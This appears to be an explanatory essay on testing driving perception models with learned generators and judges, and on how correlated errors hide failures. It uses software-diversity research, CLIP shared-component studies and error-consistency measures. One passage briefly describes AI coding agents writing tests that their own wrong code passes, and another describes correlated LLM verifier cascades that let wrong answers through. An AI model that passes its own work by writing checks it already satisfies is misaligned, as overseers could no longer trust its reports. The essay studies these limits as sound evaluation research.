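# Testing Learned Perception Models with Learned Generators and Learned Judges: The Circularity Problem

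## What do the generator, the judge and the model under test each do?

A perception model is a neural network that takes in sensor data, most often camera images, and identifies what they show. Cars, drones and robots rely on such models. The form of the output depends on the task. A classifier returns a score for each category it was trained on, and the category with the highest score is its prediction. An object detector returns boxes, sometimes thousands per image, each with its own scores, and the surrounding software keeps those with the highest scores. A segmentation model assigns every pixel a category, such as road, vehicle, pedestrian or sky.

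Developers usually test these models on labelled images held back from training and measure the share of correct answers. Such a test covers only what somebody has photographed. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare that nearly all the driving data a company collects carries little information about them. They estimate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would cover about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. At that rate, the nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles that Waymo (2026) reports would include about two fatal crashes.

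The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is one of these rare events. She was crossing the road with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test vehicle hit her. The vehicle's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune's (2019) report on the federal investigation. The software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, and by the time it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, 1.2 seconds remained.

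Generative models let a tester make such scenes instead of waiting for them. Waymo has built a world model, a learned simulator that predicts future video or sensor data, usually from the vehicle's actions. It can produce a tornado, an elephant on the road or a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, and an engineer can change the time of day with a written instruction. The missing scenes can also be ordinary. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) start with a test set that has so few night images that a model that works only by day appears to perform well. They turn some of the day images into night images and test the model again.

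### The oracle problem

People have labeled the photographs in a test set, but a new image has no label. Software engineers call the source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one for new inputs is the oracle problem. This problem is much harder for images than for a sorting routine, where a few lines of code can check the output.

A second difficulty is that the new image may not be a valid test input. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast neural networks with a square-root function, which should raise an error when it receives a negative number. A neural network has no such check, so a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even for a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella therefore define a valid input as one that a human expert can confidently label from the task's own list. A valid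 image need not be realistic, since an expert can still recognize a dog in a heavily edited picture.

In a generated test, the *model under test* is the perception model. The *generator* is the learned model that produces the images or video. A *validator* decides whether a generated image is a fair test or should be discarded, and a *label oracle* supplies the correct answer. Validators and label oracles are often learned models too. A *judge* is a learned model that does either of these jobs or scores outcomes.

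### One test, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a car's detector will report a pedestrian carrying a large mirror across the street at dusk. The mirror hides the torso and shows a reflection of the street in its place. Few fleets will have recorded such a scene.

The tester writes a prompt describing the scene, such as a view through a car's windshield of a city street at dusk, with a person crossing while carrying a large mirror. The prompt can come from a written requirement. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) writes requirements in an if-then form, such as if a vehicle is within ten meters in the same lane, the driving model shall not accelerate. The "if" half becomes the prompt, and the "shall" half becomes the check on the tested model's output. For the mirror scene, the requirement would be that if a person is crossing ahead, the detector shall report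 a pedestrian.

An image generator first uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). The best-known text encoder is part of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Training on captioned pictures brings their output vectors close together when picture and caption match and moves them apart when they do not, so the angle between an image vector and a text vector measures how well the image and text match. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator in several test tools, uses CLIP's text network to encode its prompts. The same measure can also classify images. Hashemi and colleagues compare each test image with a description of night and a description of day, take the closer one as the label, and treat the gap between the two scores as a measure of confidence.

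A diffusion model usually renders the image. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes training as adding random noise to real images step by step until only noise is left, while a network learns to predict what to remove. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and reverses these steps, using the prompt's vectors to guide each one. Latent diffusion models train and generate on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation. An add-on such as ControlNet can also hold the layout fixed, for example by making the outlines of the road and cars follow a given map.

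The generated image may not match the prompt. *MirrorVerse* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, two leading image generators at the time, had great trouble producing geometrically accurate mirror reflections. When Mozumder and colleagues used Flux to generate driving scenes, the images had cars facing the wrong way and an inconsistent camera viewpoint. They had to fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, specific set of images) before its output was usable.

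**The validator.** Early validators were variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into a distribution over short codes and a decoder that rebuilds the image from a code. Decoding a random code gives a new image, so a VAE can serve as a generator. It can also serve as a validator, because its reconstruction error is low for images like those in its training data and high for others. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a VAE as a validator. The tester has to choose the error above which an image is rejected. SelfOracle, one of the tools Riccio and Tonella examine, fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and lets the tester set the share of valid images that will be wrongly rejected, such as 1%.

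Newer pipelines use a vision-language model (VLM) for this job, which takes images and text and answers in text. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a VLM as a language model with a built-in vision component that converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with a written question. Some authors, including Hashemi and colleagues, also count CLIP as a VLM. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), Ren, Lu and colleagues give each generated driving video to an off-the-shelf VLM, with instructions to look for problems such as vanishing objects, distorted shapes and rendering glitches, and to classify the video as "Clean" or "Artifacted". The filter discards 3% of the videos. They use their videos for training, but a test pipeline can use the same filtering step unchanged.

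Either kind of validator could reject the mirror scene for the wrong reason. A VAE whose training data contained no carried mirrors may reconstruct the image badly, and a VLM told to look for distorted shapes may flag the missing torso.

If the image is kept, the label oracle must supply its correct label. The simplest oracle is the prompt. If the tester asked for a pedestrian, the label is "pedestrian", which is correct only if the generator drew one. Another common approach starts from a real image with a known label and changes only things that should not affect that label. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that test generators often assume the label still holds after such changes. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) apply this approach in *DILLEMA* with three learned models in sequence. A captioning model describes the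 photograph, a language model rewrites the caption ("foggy" becomes "snowy") and a diffusion model redraws the scene with the original outlines. What must stay the same depends on the task. For a classifier, the labelled car has to remain, whereas for segmentation, every labelled object has to remain where it was.

A VLM can also supply or check the answer. *M4World* (2026) asks a VLM yes-or-no questions, such as whether a generated scene is sunny, to check whether the generator followed its instructions. *VLTest* (2026), a method for testing VLMs, separates setting the expected answer from grading. Its judge receives the original input, the known answer and the new version of the input, and returns one of four verdicts: answer preserved, answer changed, input invalid, or abstain. A separate call then grades the output of the model under test. The first call never includes that output, so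 the output cannot affect the expected answer.

**The comparison.** Finally the detector processes the image and returns its boxes. Weissl and colleagues write the condition for a failure as

oracle(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the generated image and *f* the model under test. If the oracle's answer is "pedestrian" and no box carries that label, the log gains a failure.

A logged failure can come from an invalid image rather than an error by the model under test. Baresi and colleagues showed people 100 generated images that a standard classifier had got wrong, and the raters accepted 82.7% of them as valid. A model error can also go unlogged. If a learned label oracle and the detector both miss the person behind the mirror, their answers match and the test counts as a pass.

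### Where the training data come from

Developers train the model under test on labelled images from its domain, such as road footage with boxes around the vehicles. They often start from a network already trained on a large public collection. One of the classifiers that Weissl and colleagues test was trained first on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, and then on a set of celebrity portraits.

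Generators usually learn from general video first and then from driving video. The generator of Ren and colleagues at NVIDIA learned first from tens of millions of general clips, then from about 3.6 million driving clips (roughly 20,000 hours) that NVIDIA's own vehicles had recorded with six cameras. Waymo's world model likewise builds on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind, and Waymo credits this general training for the model's ability to generate scenes its fleet never observed. That ability is an advantage over a simulator trained only on one company's roads.

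Tuning the generator for a specific test often narrows its source of training images again. Mozumder and colleagues fine-tune their generator on the training images of the driving model they will test, because they want test images that resemble what the model was built for. Hashemi and colleagues tune theirs on real day and night images from the dataset at hand, so their method needs some real night images before it can make more.

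The VAE validators that Riccio and Tonella study learn from the same images as the model under test, again by design. VLMs learn from far larger collections of images and text, but they also help make the generators' training data. *Text2Traffic* (2025) calls it standard practice to have a VLM write the captions that an image generator learns from. *BlendFusion* (2026) uses a VLM to discard images that are hard to caption reliably, so the diffusion model trains only on the rest.

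Sometimes one company supplies the models for several roles. NVIDIA's Cosmos family includes two models that generate video and a third, a VLM, that curates and annotates it. According to another NVIDIA post, the Cosmos models were trained on over 20 million hours of robotics and driving data. In Weissl and colleagues' pipeline, the model under test also does some of the validating. The program keeps a first driving image only if the detector already finds the requested kind of object in it, and then alters the image until the detector fails. If the detector missed the pedestrian with the mirror in a first image, the program would discard that image before the test began.

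### Finding failures and arguing that failures are rare

Testers run these pipelines for two purposes, and the same result can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for the other.

The first purpose is to find failures so that developers can repair them, so the tester wants a generator that favours inputs the model gets wrong. Weissl and colleagues make up to 2,500 small adjustments to each image to steer it towards a wrong answer. Baresi and colleagues report that their generated images exposed errors 47.0% of the time, averaged over three classifiers, compared with 3.1% for the original test set. These figures don't estimate how often a classifier will fail in use, but finding failures to repair doesn't require that estimate. A person can check each logged failure, and a confirmed failure is useful even if the generator produced it in an unusual way.

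The second purpose is to argue that failures are rare enough to accept. Waymo, for instance, lists simulation among the three pillars of its case for "demonstrably safe AI". The evidence here is the tests the model passes, so their number matters. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) examines how many miles of road driving without a failure support a claim about the failure rate at 95% confidence. In the simplest version of the calculation, a model that fails on a share *p* of inputs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row, which falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 images at 95% confidence, a tester needs about 30,000 passes without a failure.

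The formula assumes that scenes appear in the test images in the same proportions as in operation, and that every pass is a true pass. A generator that seldom produces images of people with mirrors violates the first assumption, and a label oracle that misses those people violates the second. Running more tests from the same pipeline does not fix either problem. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems (2023)* likewise says that methods that use generative models to keep test inputs close to the training data find more meaningful faults but cannot guarantee safety.

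## What is the circularity argument, and how many failures could it hide?

The circularity argument concerns tests in which the generator, the judges and the model under test are all learned models. It has four premises.

1. The test exposes an error only if the generator produces the scene, the validator keeps the image and the label oracle disagrees with the model under test.
2. All of these models learned from similar data.
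3. Models that learned from similar data often share blind spots, which are kinds of input on which a model errs systematically.
4. In a shared blind spot, the generator rarely produces a usable image, the validator tends to reject it, and the label oracle tends to repeat the model's mistake.

According to the circularity argument, the test is least likely to expose the perception model's errors where that model errs most, so a clean result may show only that the models agree.

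The pipeline works in such a way that a test needs all three steps to go right, and the training data do overlap in many pipelines. The claim that similar data lead to shared blind spots is easier to dispute, because two models can learn from the same photographs and still make mistakes on different ones.

Engineers met the same problem with ordinary software in the 1980s. Checking the outputs of a safety-critical program by hand was expensive, so some proposed writing two versions, running both on many inputs and accepting any output they agreed on. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) pointed out that two earlier experiments had worked this way and could have missed any error common to both versions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes a similar argument about programs that AI agents write. An agent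 that misreads the specification can write wrong code and then write tests which that code passes. Having a second agent write the tests helps less if that agent reads the first one's code or runs on the same underlying model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists correlated errors among the drawbacks of learned judges, meaning that two models make errors on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

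"Circularity" also names a different problem in machine learning. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, describe models whose inputs contain the measurements that define the correct answer. The current definition of sepsis, for instance, requires a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score after an infection, and fixed rules compute that score from clinical measurements such as urine output. If the inputs include those measurements, a model can score almost perfectly by relearning the rules, but it then fails on patients whose measurements are missing. Removing the defining measurements from the inputs solves this problem. It does not help with the pedestrian carrying a mirror, because no fixed rule turns pixels into the label "pedestrian". In that case, the generator and the judge may err on the same scenes as the detector, so the test needs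 evidence whose errors have other causes.

### Three ways a failure stays hidden

A hidden failure is an error of the model under test that the test does not report. Suppose a car's detector would miss the pedestrian with the mirror. The test can fail to report this error in three ways.

A coverage gap is a set of situations that occur in operation but that the generator never or almost never produces. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) gives the example of a lawnmower falling from the sky. ImageNet contains such a photograph, but a generator would almost never produce one when asked for a realistic photograph of a lawnmower. World models can have a similar gap in how events end. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), recorded driving consists almost entirely of encounters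 that ended safely, so a world model trained on it tends to produce safe endings even for dangerous situations. A better judge cannot close a coverage gap, because there is no image of the missing situation for it to judge.

Alternatively, the generator produces the scene but the validator discards it. Rare hazards are unlike most training data, so a VAE validator can discard one while working as designed. This is the easiest of the three problems to investigate, because the tester can save the rejected images and have a person review a sample.

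Finally, the image may be kept while the label oracle makes the same mistake as the detector, in which case the log records an ordinary pass. Taking the label from the prompt avoids this shared error, but if the generator adds a pedestrian the prompt didn't request and the detector misses that person, the test still counts as a pass.

### Confirmed failures and clean passes

These mechanisms affect passes much more than failures. Wiles and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet classifier on generated pictures of crayfish. Adding "it is in a net" to the prompt raised the share of pictures that the classifier labelled "chainlink fence" from 0.00047% to 1.73%. The generator is unrealistic in some ways. For example, it makes about 9% of its crayfish blue, when the natural share is roughly 1 in 10,000. But once a person has confirmed that the classifier mislabelled a picture, the error stands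 regardless of flaws elsewhere in the pipeline.

A test that finds no failures may still have missed some, because the generator, the validator and the label oracle can share a blind spot. Wiles and colleagues write that their method can demonstrate failures but "cannot prove their absence". They add that meaningful probabilistic guarantees would be possible if the generator's images matched the true distribution, but a coverage gap prevents that match.

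### How large the overlap can be

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often separately written programs fail together. Their mathematics also applies to a model and its judge.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a model errs on a scene *x*. A trained network usually gives the same answer every time, so this probability is defined over a population of models. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programmers, with θ(*x*) as the share whose programs fail on input *x*. For networks, θ(*x*) is the share that err on *x* in a hypothetical population of models trained for the same task from different random starting points and on different samples of the data.

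Now draw two models from this population, one as the model under test and one as the judge. On any single scene they err independently, so the chance that both are wrong is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all scenes gives

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over scenes and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the error probability differs between scenes. The term (E[θ])² is what a tester would get by multiplying the two models' overall error rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every scene is equally hard. In every other case the two models fail together more often than the multiplication suggests.

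Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. When one coin lands tails, the 0.6 condition is more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. In the same way, an error by the detector suggests that the scene is hard, so the judge is more likely to make an error too, even if neither model influences the other.

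The effect is much larger when a few scenes are very hard. Suppose the only labels are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", so two wrong answers always agree. Suppose also that the model errs with probability 0.1% on 95% of scenes and with probability 40% on the other 5%. The judge is a learned label oracle with the same error probabilities. The table gives the expected numbers for 100,000 scenes.

| | Easy scenes | Hard scenes | All scenes |
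|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scenes | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors by the model under test | 95 | 2,000 | 2,095 |
| Errors that the judge repeats | 0.1 | 800 | 800 |
| Errors that the judge exposes | 95 | 1,200 | 1,295 |

The model's true failure rate is 2.1%. The model and the judge are both wrong on 0.80% of scenes, so the test hides 38% of the model's failures. If the judge's errors were independent of the model's across scenes, the judge would also be wrong on only 2.1% of those failures, or about 44 of the 2,095.

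A tester could not tell from the raw log that failures are missing, because the judge also wrongly fails about 1,295 scenes that the model gets right. These false alarms bring the log to about 2,590 entries, a rate of 2.6%, which looks like a cautious overestimate. If a person then reviews the log and removes the false alarms, the rate falls to 1.3%, well below the true figure. To find the missing 800 failures, somebody would also have to review the passes, where 31% of those on the hard scenes are errors.

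The formula assumes that there are only two labels and that the detector and judge err independently on any single scene. With more than two labels, they can give different wrong answers, and the test logs the disagreement, so the hidden share would be smaller. If they were fine-tuned from the same network, they may not err independently even on a single scene, and the hidden share could then be larger. The formula also gives an average over many possible pairs of models. A particular pair can do better or worse, as Eckhardt and Lee note about pairs of programs.

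### When the judge errs on different scenes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own error probability for each input. For a model *M* and a judge *J*, the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = E[θ*ₘ*] · E[θ*ⱼ*] + Cov(θ*ₘ*, θ*ⱼ*).

The covariance is positive when the same scenes tend to be hard for both the model and the judge, and negative when scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, if the judge has trouble with a completely different 5% of scenes, the test hides only about 0.2% of the model's failures, fewer than it would under independence. If half of the judge's hard scenes are also hard for the model, the test hides 19%.

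A tester would therefore prefer a judge with a negative covariance, but it is hard to show that a judge has one. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, there is no apparent way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation for the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment. They found a negative one only in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the review describes as rather contrived. Using different methods still helps when the covariance is positive, as long as it is smaller than with a single method. The gain can disappear if the alternative judge is much less accurate overall.

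Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to ways of finding faults, which is closer to what a judge does. If a procedure misses a fault once, that fault is probably hard for it to find, so repeating the procedure finds fewer faults than it would if the runs were independent. Switching to another procedure can help more than repeating the first. They also think the covariance is easier to estimate for fault-finding procedures than for separately written programs. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to image classifiers.

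### Why more tests or more judges may not help

Suppose instead that the generator cannot render the hard scenes, but a person labels every image it does make correctly. The measured failure rate will be about 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. After a million images, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.094% to 0.106%. Ten million images would narrow the interval, but it would still exclude the true rate.

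Wiles and colleagues report a gap that may have this cause. They generated 9.1 million images of Persian cats from a plain prompt, and a classifier failed on 0.11% of them. The same classifier failed on 16% of the real Persian cats in ImageNet's test set. They suggest that the generator may be making more typical, conservative pictures.

Smaller losses at each step also compound. If the generator produces hard scenes at half their real rate, the validator discards half of those, and the judge detects 60% of the failures in the scenes that remain, the test reports 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 15% of the hard-scene failures that a faithful test would find.

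Adding judges helps only with the last of these steps. Suppose an image in the worked example passes only if every judge agrees with the model. One judge leaves 38% of the failures hidden, two leave 15% and three leave 6%. If the errors were independent, two judges would leave 0.04%. If the models always erred on the hard scenes, instead of 40% of the time, no number of such judges would expose any of those errors.

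*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) develops this point for language models that check each other's answers. In one simulation, half the answers are initially wrong, each check catches 70% of the wrong ones on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers accepted after five checks would be wrong, but the true figure is 4.7%. After ten checks, assuming independence underestimates the error rate by a factor of about 3,000. The wrong answers that pass the early checks are also the most likely to pass the later ones. Han recommends changing the kind of model or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

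### Knight and Leveson's experiment

These formulas show what happens if errors overlap. Knight and Leveson measured whether they do, for programs that people wrote separately.

Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the study. Nine programs came from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

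Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The reference program could have shared an error with all the others, which is the circularity problem again, but Knight and Leveson note that any such error would only have strengthened their result.

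The shared faults were often subtle. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The common failures that Knight and Leveson first analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain the overlap.

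The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA had helped develop the idea of running several program versions together. He and several of his former students blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". They also objected that the task was small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They said that in their own study, only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 that the programmers removed before acceptance.

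Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which were only an entry check. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that overlapped with those of a student with none. Counting identical faults was also the wrong measure, because two programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The UCLA study had not tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did test for it, using 20 programs and a development method close to the one the critics preferred. That group also rejected independence.

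The critics' argument about testing had better support. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a study of 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, fewer than 12% of which were correlated. Most of the correlated faults were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Better development may therefore remove many correlated faults, but it does not make the remaining ones independent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied.

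They also never concluded that a second version is useless. *Modelling software design diversity* reports that, in their data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is weak evidence about any particular group.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study varied the agent system, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry check. Across a million tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting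 still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

A tester who wants to rely on independence for a very safe system may also be unable to verify it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software requires, no feasible experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently.

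## Why would separately built models share blind spots?

Knight and Leveson's students shared little more than a task, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Developers of neural networks have much more in common, since they collect images from the same websites, reuse one another's networks and train on the same labels. Any of these habits could give a generator, a judge and a model under test the same blind spots, but the evidence is much stronger for some habits than for others.

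### Similar training data

Two companies that separately collect pictures from the web will both end up with many pictures of dogs and very few of wormsnakes. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much this imbalance matters. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appears in five large collections of captioned images. A training example counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging network found it in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators, many of them variants of Stable Diffusion.

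Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples of a concept raised performance by about the same amount. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds five points of accuracy, the next five points require 10,000 pictures. The pattern held without the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. It also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

The evidence is weaker for generators than for classifiers. One of the automatic measures was a learned score of how attractive an image looks, which is a poor guide to whether it shows the right object. Another used CLIP to measure how well the image matches the prompt, but some of the generators also use CLIP to encode their prompts, so the measure was not independent of them. Human ratings, which do not depend on CLIP, showed similar trends.

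Models trained on different collections can share blind spots because the collections tend to lack the same concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four of the collections correlate at between 0.63 and 0.97, even though the collections range from 3 million to 400 million images and were filtered differently. More than two-thirds of the concepts are almost absent from them, relative to their size.

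To test rare concepts directly, the same team gathered 130,000 photographs of the 290 rarest, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, into a dataset called "Let It Wag!". All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Stable Diffusion models often drew these concepts incorrectly, failing, for example, to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument. Tests built with such a generator could therefore lack correct images of the concepts that such a classifier recognizes least well.

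The problem may also have been shrinking, since among the larger CLIP models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. Rarity may not explain the whole drop either, because some of the rare concepts are animals that are easy to confuse with their close relatives. The study also counts only single concepts. "Person" and "mirror" are both common words, so these counts do not show that the pedestrian with the mirror is an unusual combination.

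### Shared components

Some systems share errors more directly because they contain the same network. Suppose the generator uses CLIP's text encoder, and the validator uses CLIP to check that the image matches the prompt. If CLIP turns two different descriptions into almost the same vector, the generator receives almost the same input for both. The validator also gives both descriptions almost the same score for any image, so it is unlikely to detect that the generator generated an image of the wrong one.

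*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces a tool called MultiMon. It compares every pair of sentences in a large set of captions and looks for pairs that CLIP encodes alike but a separate, text-only model encodes as different, such as a table with a few cups and a table with many cups. It gives the 150 pairs that CLIP encodes most alike to GPT-4, which describes the general patterns behind them and writes new pairs that fit each pattern. MultiMon found 14 patterns, including negation, numbers and spatial relationships.

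To test whether these confusions cause errors in generated images, the team compared 100 of MultiMon's pairs with 100 from a baseline that started from random captions. They gave each pair to one of four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney 5.1). Two authors labelled the images without knowing which method had supplied the text. A pair counted as a failure if at least one of its images did not match its description. The generators failed on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's. When the team steered the search towards driving, the failures included a car in the wrong lane and a video of a car running a red light.

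Changing the text encoder removes only some of these errors. Tong and colleagues gave 27 inputs from their own figures to two generators that do not rely on CLIP in the same way. DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 text encoder, failed on 70.8%, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one, failed on 69.3%. The sample is small and was chosen to illustrate failures, so the percentages are a poor guide to failure rates on ordinary prompts. T5 also had its own weaknesses. For example, it had trouble with ambiguous pronouns, while a CLIP-based version of Stable Diffusion did not.

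CLIP's image encoder can spread errors in the same way, because many VLMs use it to process images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for "CLIP-blind pairs", pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP encodes almost identically. DINOv2, a network trained on images without text, served as the reference for visual difference. A pair qualified if the similarity between its two encodings was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

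The researchers built the MMVP benchmark from 150 such pairs, with simple questions like whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A VLM scored on a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would give 25%, and most of the VLMs scored below that. The questions fell into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs that use CLIP's image encoder, scores on these patterns had a correlation above 0.7 with CLIP's own. Larger CLIP models improved on only two of the nine patterns.

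This looks like a case of inherited blind spots, but nine patterns are few for a correlation, and a later experiment complicates that explanation. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with VLMs that contain the same image encoder, with its weights frozen. One test used pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP matched both photographs to the correct captions in 1.9% of pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. On MMVP, with a different scoring method from the original, CLIP scored 14.0% and the VLMs between 30.7% and 50.0%.

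The encoder had therefore kept much of the information that CLIP seemed to miss. CLIP reduces each image to one summary vector before comparing it with a text, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image, to its language model. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector, it scored 8.7% on the left-right pairs, compared with 68.9% for their retrained version of the full model. Giving CLIP a stronger text encoder did not solve the problem. A tester can remove some shared errors by replacing a CLIP validator with a VLM, even if both contain the same encoder. However, every VLM in the MMVP comparison still failed on at least half of the pairs.

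### Common labels and common ancestors

The longest record of shared errors comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared every pair among 66 of them. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. With the same accuracies but independent errors, the figure would have been 62%.

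If one classifier judges another and both have the average accuracy of 75.6%, each is wrong on 24.4% of images. Exactly one of them is wrong on 15% of images, so each is wrong alone on about 7.5%, and both are wrong on about 17%. The judge is therefore wrong on about 69% of the images that the first classifier gets wrong, compared with 24% if their errors were independent. It would miss at most that 69% of failures, because the two classifiers can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would reveal the failure.

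Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this kind of comparison into a single number, which they call error consistency:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

"Overlap" is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and the expected overlap is what that share would be if the models erred independently. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of 1 means both models err on exactly the same images. The averages from Mania and colleagues correspond to a κ of about 0.6.

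Geirhos and colleagues also compared networks with people, using line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more consistently than people did, whatever the networks' architecture. κ between networks and people was close to zero for the line drawings and the mixed pictures. People also made mistakes on these images, but mostly different ones from the networks.

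Both studies describe the image classifiers of their time, nearly all of which had learned from the same photographs with the same labels, so the studies cannot separate the effect of the photographs from that of the labels or the training methods. Labels could contribute if annotators follow a rule that leaves out people who are mostly hidden behind an object. Every detector that learns from those labels will then tend to miss such people, including the pedestrian with the mirror. Wrong labels in the test set make every model that gives the right answer look wrong on the same image, which inflates the measured overlap.

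*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) comes closer to separating the causes. Li, Sarna and Lin trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 small pictures of everyday objects and animals. Similar methods made similar errors, with strong correlations between two convolutional networks (the type most common in image recognition before about 2020) and between two methods based on decision trees. But the convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other methods, even though all of them had learned from the same pictures.

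This is evidence against the simplest version of the circularity argument, in which similar data are enough to produce shared blind spots. But the experiment was small, with 500 test images and models that the researchers had not tried to make accurate, and it included methods such as logistic regression that nobody would use to detect pedestrians. In a real pipeline, the generator, the judge and the model under test are all likely to be large neural networks, so they would usually be similar in method, which mattered here, as well as in data.

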